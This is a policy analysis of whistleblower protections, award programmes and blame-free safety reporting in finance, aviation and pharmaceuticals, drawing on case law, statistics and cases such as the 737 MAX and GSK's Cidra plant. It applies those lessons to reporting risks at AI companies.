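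Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Somers had told only his managers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act did not protect him. An SEC rule had extended the protection to people who reported internally, but the justices refused to follow it because the statute was clear. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg acknowledged that this reading "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018).

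After this ruling, an employee who tells only her manager must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, with its short deadline. To get Dodd-Frank's protection, she must tell the SEC before the company retaliates. Giving the company a chance to fix the problem first is therefore risky. The SEC received a record number of tips in fiscal 2018, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018), a law firm's alert, lists the ruling as a likely contributor. But the SEC also made two of its largest awards that year, which may have attracted tips too.

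### Murray's case after the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that a worker does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. But in February 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, again threw out the verdict that had awarded Trevor Murray money, this time because of an instruction to the jury. The trial judge had told jurors that Murray's report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision to fire him. The appeals court held that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025).

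The difference would matter if a bank had to dismiss one of two analysts, and their manager resented one for reporting a trader but chose her because her clients had left. Under the trial judge's instruction, a jury might decide that such resentment tends to affect dismissals, and the bank would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the appeals court's rule, she would first have to show that her report actually helped cause her dismissal.

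According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Murray argued that this would stop workers from relying on evidence such as the employer's knowledge of a report and the short time between the report and the dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 24 November 2025, almost 14 years after UBS fired him. He had won a $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal costs but had already lost both.

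S. 1792 takes its burden of proof from the same section of the aviation law. If Congress passes it, AI companies will be able to cite the Second Circuit's ruling, which binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Congress could prevent this by defining "contributing factor" in the bill.

### Rule 21F-17 and silencing agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on this rule.

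The SEC's case against D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, concerned similar agreements. The firm made new employees promise not to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for reports to the SEC. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, departing employees also had to state that they had not complained to any government agency. In September 2023 D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million. The firm had told staff in a 2017 policy that they were free to contact regulators, but it kept using contracts that implied otherwise.

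The same month, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up any whistleblower award. The case is relevant to employees of private AI companies because the SEC applied Rule 21F-17 to a private company, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on retaliation mostly covers listed ones. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, so it would not invalidate an agreement that stopped someone from telling a health agency about a dangerous model.

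### How often workers won

Sarbanes-Oxley's burden of proof favors workers, and the law's supporters expected many of them to win. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) tested this against the Labor Department's decisions from the law's first three years, more than 700 from investigations and appeals combined.

The investigations began with 470 complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about company directors' legal liability. Investigators decided 361 of them. Employees won 13 of those, or 3.6%, according to The Employment Law Group, a law firm. Workers who appealed won 6.5% of the time.

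These figures probably understate how many workers gained something, because 109 complaints never reached a decision and some of them may have been settled. But even if all 109 had been settled on good terms, about three-quarters of the people who complained would have gained nothing from the investigation.

Results did not improve over the next five years. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) found that by June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066. Employers' lawyers told the Center that employees rarely won because their claims were weak. Weak claims probably explain some of the losses, especially if companies settled the strongest cases.

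Moberly found two other explanations. Officials interpreted the law's limits strictly, so many workers lost on questions such as whether the act covered their employer or whether they had met the deadline, then 90 days. Investigators also tended to misapply the burden of proof. Employers won almost 90% of the cases decided on causation, according to Compliance Week, even though Congress had written that part of the law to favour employees.

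Dodd-Frank later extended the deadline to 180 days and confirmed that workers could have a jury trial. In *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, published ten years after the act, Moberly credits it with starting a decade of wider legal protection. Win rates do not measure that benefit, but it did little for the workers who lost their cases.

### Who uncovers fraud, and what happens to them

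*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators exposed 13% each.

In 82% of cases where the whistleblowing employee was named, that person alleged having been fired, having quit under pressure or having lost important responsibilities. The figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts, and it may overstate the usual risk because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous. Most of the period covered also came before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Still, the figure helps explain why an employee who expects to recover no more than her old job and lost wages might keep quiet.

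The researchers also found that employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, and the federal False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against it. The gap suggests that money persuades people to come forward. However, there were few employee cases, and health care differs in other ways. For example, its staff may find fraudulent bills easier to recognise than misleading accounts.

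### Whether awards produce better cases and less fraud

Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) looked at enforcement actions for false financial reporting from 1978 to 2012. When a whistleblower was involved, companies paid about $93 million more in penalties and guilty executives received prison sentences about 27 months longer. Regulators also started proceedings sooner. The associations are strong, but whistleblowers may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's awards, so the study supports the value of insiders more than the value of paying them.

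Britain's financial regulators studied the American programme in 2014 and decided against copying it. They saw no evidence at the time that payments increased the number or quality of reports.

Later research on deterrence gives awards more support. Dodd-Frank applied to every US public company at once, which made it hard to find a comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022) used companies that already faced whistleblower awards under state laws. They found that accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at companies newly exposed to awards, relative to this group. Since awards should make fraud easier to detect, a fall in known fraud is fairly persuasive evidence that companies committed less of it. The result still depends on the two groups being alike in other respects.

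Wilde (2017) examined companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. For at least two years after the complaints, these companies had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. This suggests that a whistleblower can improve a company's behaviour even if she loses her own case, although pressure from auditors and investors may also have contributed.

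### Weak claims and bypassed managers

Critics worry that awards attract people with nothing useful to report. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Even without their tips, the SEC receives thousands of tips for every few dozen awards it makes. Awards often come several years after the tip, so these figures do not give an exact success rate, but most tips clearly never earn any money.

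SEC staff bear much of the burden of weak tips because they have to sort them. A company may never hear about a tip that the agency ignores. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for payment, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. It also denied awards to 275 people that year. Some had sent nothing original, and others had given information that investigators never used.

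The other worry is that employees will skip their company's internal channel in the hope of a large payment. The SEC's rules discourage this by allowing larger awards for people who report internally, and by treating a tip as having arrived on the date of the internal report if the person contacts the agency within 120 days. In fiscal 2025 the agency reduced no awards for interference with a company's internal system, though it reduced eight because the whistleblower had waited too long.

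About three-quarters of the current and former company insiders who received awards in fiscal 2021 had raised their concerns internally first. Awards and internal channels can therefore coexist, though awards may still affect where people report. Award recipients may also be more careful than the thousands of people whose tips earn no award. *Digital Realty* probably gives employees a stronger reason than the awards do to bypass their managers, because it denies Dodd-Frank's protection to anyone who reports only inside the company.

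Payments can also weaken other motives for reporting. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of misconduct. When people already felt a strong moral duty to report, money was often unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive. Many AI safety researchers chose their work because they worry about the dangers of AI, so they may resemble this group more than a typical accountant does, and may need career protection more than a reward.

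### Applying the record to AI

In Sarbanes-Oxley's early years, its generous burden of proof did little for workers who officials decided were not covered or had filed too late. AI laws could have the same problems. S. 1792 has the aviation law's 90-day limit for complaints, the same limit Sarbanes-Oxley had then. SB 53 protects warnings of danger only when they come from "covered employees," a term whose meaning is still unclear. Congress and California could fix both problems without changing the burden of proof.

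A ban on silencing agreements would transfer well from finance to AI, because an agency could enforce it before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. The ban would need to name the agencies that employees may contact.

Awards are much harder to transfer to AI, because they are a share of a fine, and regulators can fine a company only if it has broken a rule. Suppose a researcher finds that her company's new model gives novices real help in making a pathogen. The company has followed its safety framework, which is too weak to prevent the release, and has made no false public statements. If no regulator can fine the company, an award of 30% of the penalty would be worth nothing, so the award system would give her no reason to report the kind of danger that supporters of the federal bills most want to hear about.

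Even where an AI company breaks a rule, the fine may be too small to fund a worthwhile award. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A programme that copied the SEC's rules would pay nothing for a single violation, because those rules require sanctions above $1 million. Without that minimum, the largest award for a single violation would be $300,000, about half a year's pay for a typical engineer at Anthropic. An employee with several million dollars in unvested shares would take a large financial risk by reporting.

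The SEC's whistleblower programme could cover some AI cases. If an AI company told investors that its model had passed every safety test when it had failed several, an employee could report securities fraud. The award might be large, since the penalty could reflect the amount investors had put in. But the SEC would be punishing the lie to investors, so it would have no case against a company that disclosed the test results and released the model anyway.

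Lawmakers could instead offer a fixed payment for a useful warning, whether or not anyone had broken a rule, but they would have to decide what counts as useful. In finance, the SEC can check invoices against bank records, and a successful case confirms that the tip was sound. A warning about an AI model is often a prediction. If the company adds a safeguard and nothing happens, nobody can be sure that the warning prevented a disaster. Paying for such warnings would also give people an incentive to exaggerate.

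Lawmakers would also have to decide whether safety staff could collect rewards. The SEC generally does not pay compliance officers and internal auditors for what they learn in their jobs, because their companies already pay them to find problems. They can qualify if they first report the information internally and wait 120 days, or if an exception applies, such as a need to prevent serious harm to investors. AI safety researchers do similar work, so the same rule would exclude many of the people best placed to give a warning, or make them wait 120 days, far longer than OpenAI's four-week delay of Astra.

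## Does reporting without blame work better? The record in aviation

US financial regulators pay people to report other people's wrongdoing. Aviation relies more on people who report mistakes, often their own, in return for a promise of leniency. Aviation also has a law against retaliation, AIR21, and several later whistleblower statutes copied its procedure.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

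On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

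The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, decided to collect reports of such near misses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so it paid NASA to run the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude and descends 500 feet too low, but nothing else goes wrong. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports it:

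1. She sends NASA an account of the error, on paper or online. Her name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name still on it.
3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It can contact her first if it needs more detail.
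4. An analyst removes anything else that could identify her or other people in the report.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. It also publishes many of the anonymous reports in a database that anyone can search.

The FAA cannot use her report as evidence against her. If it learns of the error another way, such as from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove she sent the report within ten days. The error must also have been inadvertent and her first known violation in five years, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that she is unfit to fly. This protects her only from the FAA, so her airline could still discipline her if it found out.

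The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts based on these reports. Many reports showed how easily non-essential conversation and tasks lead to mistakes. They contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from both during critical phases of flight, such as take-off and landing.

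NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports shows that people trust it, but pilots use it far more than some other groups. In February 2026 pilots sent 69% of reports, while mechanics sent 3%. NASA's published breakdown has no separate category for people who design or build aircraft.

### The airlines' own programmes

Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own company, which has an agreement with the FAA. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually a union reviews the reports. Air Facts Journal reports that more than 500 organisations have such agreements, but warns that pilots' protection depends on the circumstances.

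An ASAP can deal with a particular fault faster than ASRS can, because the company knows which crew and aircraft were involved. But the reporter has to trust her employer as well as the regulator.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how well a programme works. An ASAP for charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that flying might have become safer, but also that fewer people might be taking part.

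### Eighty-five reports before a collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Pilots had been reporting close calls there for years. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash.

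From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots filed 85 ASAP reports about close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport. ASRS and a similar programme for air traffic controllers also received reports. Helicopters could fly along the river's east bank at up to 200 feet, only about 75 feet below planes approaching one of the runways.

After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt the idea. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on helicopter charts, but it refused because it used such markings only for hazards on the ground.

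The voluntary reports also greatly understated the problem. An automated FAA system recorded planes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month. The FAA staff who reviewed its alerts looked mostly for broken rules rather than collision risk. The Army learned even less from its own reporting system, because pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

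Reporting without blame had revealed the danger, but the people who could have moved the route did not act. OpenAI's executives reportedly responded similarly when two employees warned them about poor monitoring.

Controllers at the airport told investigators they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns through their no-blame programme. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and some people agreed to speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. The promise of leniency made incidents easier to report but did not remove the fear of challenging managers.

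### AIR21

AIR21, passed in 2000, deals with that fear at private companies. The current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, forbids employers to punish workers for reporting to the employer or the federal government a violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. Workers can also refuse tasks they reasonably believe would break these rules, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*.

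The San Francisco Public Press counts AIR21, aviation's whistleblower law, among those that protect warnings about lawful practices, but the law's text mentions only violations. An airline pilot who complained about the helicopter route in Washington might therefore have needed to name a rule that someone was breaking in order to be protected. The pilot could have cited an FAA order that required annual reviews of helicopter routes. The agency could not show that it had done those reviews, but a pilot would have been unlikely to know that.

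Under AIR21, a worker has 90 days to complain to OSHA, which applies the contributing-factor test. If OSHA finds for her, it can order the company to take her back, and the company must do so even while it contests the decision. Either side can then ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge and later appeal to a federal court. AIR21 does not let the worker take her case to a jury if the department is slow, which S. 1792 would allow.

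The original law covered airlines and their contractors. In response to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress extended it to aircraft makers and their suppliers in December 2020 through the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*.

Complaints did not surge after the extension. OSHA opened 67 AIR21 cases in fiscal 2020, 57 in 2021 and 64 in 2023, although the pandemic may have kept the numbers down. The table compares the results of AIR21 complaints with those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, using OSHA's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023.

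| Result | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 13 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| The parties settled | 81 (17%) | 156 (19%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 330 (68%) | 466 (58%) |
| The worker withdrew it | 60 (12%) | 83 (10%) |
| The worker took it to federal court | 0 | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 484 | 803 |

About one in five aviation workers who filed complaints got a settlement or a favourable decision, roughly the same share as in finance. The figures don't show how much the settlements were worth, how many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed, or who won on appeal. They don't suggest that the law works better in aviation, even though workers there can cite detailed safety rules.

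### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's planes

The FAA has to approve the design of every airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests or inspect parts on the agency's behalf, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by a panel of outside experts. These employees must act independently of Boeing while doing this work, but Boeing still pays them.

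Like safety staff with a veto at an AI company, they know the product well and can refuse to approve it, but their employer wants it on the market.

The 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After an 18-month investigation, staff for the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and poor supervision by the FAA. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

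The committee also obtained a survey Boeing carried out in November 2016, while seeking approval for the plane. Peter DeFazio, then the committee's chair, told a hearing in 2019 that 39% of the employees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, but the result should still have alarmed Boeing, because these employees' approval was supposed to be independent.

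After the crashes, Boeing opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, later moved the employees who certify its planes into a separate organisation, and appointed an ombudsperson to advise them.

The expert panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and studied seven surveys by Boeing and its unions. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. Managers could still influence the certifying employees' pay and their ranking for temporary layoffs. Some of these employees said their bosses had treated them differently or given them new assignments after they raised concerns about interference.

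The panel also found that some employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and that most preferred to tell their managers about problems. But those managers might have to investigate reports about their own part of the company. Boeing also did not consistently tell people what happened to their reports. It had an ASAP in Washington state but not at every site. The panel published no percentages from the seven surveys, so it is unclear how widespread the fear of retaliation was.

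FAA staff told the panel about cases where their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's specialists and Boeing's certifying employees, without consulting either group. A similar agreement between an AI company's executives and a regulator could undermine a safety team's veto without the company firing anyone.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). One was for Boeing to set up ASAPs at all its sites.

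A law against retaliation may offer little to someone who accuses a manufacturer, as John Barnett's case illustrates. Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, filed an AIR21 complaint in 2017, alleging that the company had punished him for reporting defects. OSHA dismissed the complaint, and he appealed. He died by suicide in March 2024, during a week when lawyers were questioning him for the case. Seven years after he complained, the Labor Department's judge had not yet held a hearing.

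### Honest errors and accusations at AI companies

ASRS collects reports of honest errors from many people, most of whom are not accusing anyone, while AIR21 protects a person who accuses an employer of breaking the rules. AI companies have some problems that call for the first approach and some that call for the second.

The configuration error that gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access in September 2026 is a good candidate for reporting without blame. The engineer who makes such an error may be the first to notice it, but may hide it if she expects to lose her job over it. The same is true of a tester who realises that last month's safety test used the wrong version of a model, or a reviewer who dismissed an alert that turned out to be real. None of them needs protection as a whistleblower, because they would be reporting their own mistakes.

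Sharing such reports could also help other companies. In 1974, TWA's rival could not share the early sign it had spotted. If OpenAI or Anthropic had spotted and shared an early sign that its models could get into outside systems, the other could have checked its own tests for the same weakness.

An anonymous reporting system would not have helped Devin Kim much in his dispute with xAI, because by his account the company's leaders already knew who was complaining. If he is right, he needed protection from his employer instead.

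A report about an error can also turn into an accusation. The first warning that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate could have been a routine report about a technical gap. Once executives had decided to go ahead anyway, anyone who took the matter further was challenging their judgment, and a promise to forgive honest mistakes would not have protected that person.

### Proposals for AI incident reporting

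*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, comes close to proposing such a system for AI. It calls for standard forms for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. But the proposal is mainly for outside researchers, so it would do little for an employee who wants to admit a mistake.

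California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead make incident reports compulsory. Requiring reports suits serious incidents, which a company might prefer to hide, but the laws leave out most near misses.

A no-blame system could collect the near misses, but it would need some changes to work for AI:

- **The reward for reporting.** Pilots report partly to protect their licences, which AI researchers don't have. The promise of leniency would have to come from their employers, as in an ASAP. A company could agree not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within ten days, while excluding deliberate violations and leaks.
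- **Anonymity.** Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. An unusual detail about training could reveal the company and even the team. The organisation running the system might have to publish general patterns instead of individual reports.
- **Permission to report.** An employee who described an incident to an outside organisation could break her company's confidentiality rules. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers would make many people hesitate, so companies would have to state in writing what staff may share.
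- **The recipient.** NASA understands aviation but does not punish pilots, and it bars ASRS analysts from working for the FAA or airlines at the same time. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of the necessary expertise. But if Congress gave it the power to block releases, companies and their staff might become less willing to tell it about mistakes.

Such a system could also help people who have to challenge their bosses. Executives can dismiss one employee's complaint about monitoring as a difference of opinion, but they would find that harder if 20 colleagues had separately reported alerts that nobody checked. The FAA had far more evidence than that about the helicopter route and still didn't act on it, so someone outside the company would also need the power to demand an answer.

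## Does the power to reject a product survive commercial pressure? The record in drug making and banking

US and EU law lets quality staff at drug factories refuse to release any batch of medicine. Few safety teams at AI companies have that power over their products. A bank's chief risk officer can object to dangerous lending but usually can't forbid it. Cases in both industries show what can happen when a refusal would cost a lot of money.

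### The American quality unit

The federal regulation *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) requires any company that makes drugs for the American market to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects manufacturing procedures that affect quality, and checks that any production errors have been fully investigated. The company must put the unit's duties in writing.

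Suppose a tablet should contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose, and samples from a new batch contain 86%. Unless an investigation finds a laboratory error, the quality control unit must reject the batch. The limit is part of what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, so it applies even if the plant manager believes that 86% would harm nobody. The plant also can't keep testing new samples until one passes, a practice that a federal judge condemned in *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993).

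The regulation does not specify who appoints the quality unit's staff or whether executives can overrule them. In practice the company appoints and pays them. But a manager who shipped a rejected batch would be breaking the regulation, and a drug made in breach of manufacturing standards is legally "adulterated", so selling it is an offence. FDA inspectors look for such breaches. FDAnews describes a company they cited because someone outside the quality unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream. The company's written procedures also did not mention the unit's authority to reject batches.

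The duty belongs to the unit rather than to a named person, but executives can still be personally liable. Under *United States v. Park* (1975), a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation can be convicted even if they did not know about it.

### The European Qualified Person

EU law makes one person answerable for each batch of medicine. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a manufacturer to always have at least one "Qualified Person" available, with relevant scientific training and normally two years' practical experience. The manufacturer chooses this person, and a qualified owner may take the role, so the directive does not require independence from the business.

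The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the detailed rules. Before a batch of medicine can be sold, a Qualified Person must certify that the company made and tested it according to the law, the standards of good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's permission to sell it. Until then the batch stays in quarantine. The Qualified Person can delegate many of the checks, such as confirming that staff have finished investigating a failed test, but must personally ensure that each certification is recorded in a register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years.

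The Qualified Person has little freedom to excuse a fault. If something unexpected happens during manufacture, she may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and an assessment finds that any effect on quality or safety would be negligible. She doesn't decide whether the medicine's benefits justify its side effects, because the regulator did that when it authorised the medicine.

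Management cannot lawfully sell a batch that its Qualified Person refuses to certify. It could replace her or ask another Qualified Person to look at the batch, and the directive's articles on the role do not forbid dismissing her for a refusal. But a replacement would have the same legal duties, and any Qualified Person who gives in to her employer risks her career. Under *Manufacture and Importation*, the part of the directive on making medicines, EU countries must enforce those duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting them.

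The EU has just replaced its main medicines laws. The new laws enter into force on 23 December 2026, with a transition period until 2028, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the proposal for the new directive kept the Qualified Person and listed the required qualifications in an annex.

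### GlaxoSmithKline's plant in Cidra

GlaxoSmithKline's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, made about $5.5 billion worth of drugs a year and was the company's most important plant. In July 2002 the FDA sent it a warning letter about contaminated ointment and other failures. The company sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to lead the repairs. Her account is in the *Third Amended Complaint* (2008), filed by her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick. It is one side's version and was never tested at trial.

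On 14 August 2002, Eckard learned from an internal presentation that patients, pharmacies and doctors had complained of finding the wrong tablets in bottles. The plant had told the FDA that the mix-ups could not have happened there, although staff had found nine similar mix-ups on site. The plant also had 283 overdue investigations into manufacturing problems, and more than 20,000 pieces of equipment urgently needed calibration.

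Eckard phoned GlaxoSmithKline's vice president for quality in North America that day and recommended that the company stop all shipments from Cidra, halt production for two weeks and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. The next day she made the same recommendations to the senior vice president for global quality. She did not have the power to order any of these steps. According to the complaint, only that senior vice president and the head of manufacturing did, and neither of them ordered any.

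The complaint alleges a commercial motive. The FDA had said it would not approve two new drugs made at Cidra, Avandamet and Factive, until it had inspected the plant again and accepted the company's response to the warning letter. If the company had followed Eckard's advice, it would have had to report new problems weeks before the inspection. The FDA approved Avandamet in October 2002. Eckard alleges that the plant then disbanded the repair teams, and that in January 2003 its managers misled the FDA about their progress.

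GlaxoSmithKline also hired consultants to review about 500 laboratory investigations. The consultants disagreed with the plant's conclusions in at least 30, but under their agreement with the company, the plant itself would reinvestigate those cases. In early 2003 the director of manufacturing and packaging became the plant's director of quality, which put him in charge of judging products from the operation he had just run. That April, Eckard sent seven managers a memo on the worst risks. None replied, and in May the company made her redundant against her wishes.

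She called the company's compliance department in July and August 2003, decided that it lacked the authority to fix anything, and contacted the FDA. By October the agency was investigating. It later seized all stocks of Avandamet and Paxil CR, an antidepressant, and placed the plant under outside supervision by court order, according to Getnick & Getnick's *Pharmaceuticals*. The plant closed afterward.

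In October 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to releasing four adulterated drugs made at Cidra between 2001 and 2005. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* describes an ointment and an injection that might contain microorganisms, antidepressant tablets that split, and diabetes tablets with too much or too little active ingredient. Prosecutors also alleged that the plant had a longstanding problem with mixed-up tablets, which supports Eckard's warning eight years earlier. An FBI official said the company had disregarded the possible harm "to avoid lost profits".

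The $750 million settlement equalled the value of about seven weeks of the plant's output in 2002. Losing the stock and then the factory may have cost the company more, but all these losses came years after the decision to keep shipping.

The quality unit at Cidra had the legal power to reject batches, but senior quality executives did not use their own authority to stop production, and the plant's quality staff kept releasing drugs. The complaint does not show that anyone shipped any over the unit's refusal. A veto at an AI company could also go unused if its holder wanted the launch to succeed as much as the chief executive did.

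### The False Claims Act

Eckard received about $96 million, although no law pays people simply for reporting a badly run factory. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. The complaint stays secret while officials investigate and decide whether to join. A company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim.

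Her lawyers argued that Medicare, Medicaid and other public health programmes had not received the quality of drugs they paid for. Her award was 22% of the federal part of the settlement. As with SEC awards, a whistleblower is paid only if the government recovers money.

Jaensch and Fleder (2010), two lawyers writing on an FDA law blog, observed that breaches of manufacturing standards normally lead to private discussions between the company and the FDA. At Cidra, a lawsuit by Eckard, a dismissed employee, turned the breaches into a case that they expected to shock the industry. But the FDA had begun investigating after Eckard phoned, before she sued, so the prospect of an award was not needed to start the inspection.

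The act could apply to AI companies that lie to government customers about safety tests. Like the SEC's programme, it would not help an employee whose company had described a dangerous model honestly.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, then India's largest maker of generic drugs, falsified the evidence that a quality unit depends on. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) recounts that in August 2004 the company's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur to investigate its data. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with its actual records. Their report covered more than 120 drugs sold in 40 countries, Thakur told The Quint, and it found false data across the business.

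Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board on 14 October 2004. The board's chairman and the president of pharmaceuticals, Malvinder Singh, attended, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). By Thakur's account, someone asked the company secretary to leave, and the minutes were later destroyed. Kumar soon resigned. Thakur left in 2005, wrote to the FDA, and later sued under the False Claims Act.

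The government eventually obtained a court order against Ranbaxy at the FDA's request. In May 2013 the company pleaded guilty to seven federal counts, including selling adulterated drugs and making intentionally false statements to the government. It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Down To Earth's *Ranbaxy to pay $500 million to settle cases in US* reported that Thakur was entitled to $48.6 million.

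Ranbaxy admitted that its testing records were incomplete. It had also kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed a test of how quickly it breaks down, according to Getnick & Getnick's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*. A reviewer can't reject a batch over a failed test if she never sees the result. Kumar had direct access to the board and used it, but that did not solve the problem. Someone outside the company had to compare its reports with its raw data.

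Cidra and Ranbaxy are famous because the safeguards failed. When a quality manager rejects a batch and her employer accepts the loss, there is no lawsuit and usually no news story. Nobody publishes a count of such refusals, so the two cases can't show how often the power to reject a product works.

### What other drug-industry whistleblowers did first

Like Eckard, whistleblowers at drug companies often warn their managers before going to the government. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act in cases that settled between 2001 and 2009. Twenty-two of them had worked for the company they sued, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem internally by talking to superiors, filing a complaint, or both. The companies usually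 dismissed their concerns or told them to do their jobs.

Nearly all of the 22 insiders described serious and lasting harm, including retaliation and damage to their careers. At least eight reported devastating financial consequences. The four outsiders described no comparable harm, which suggests that the insiders suffered because their employers had power over them and not just because lawsuits are stressful.

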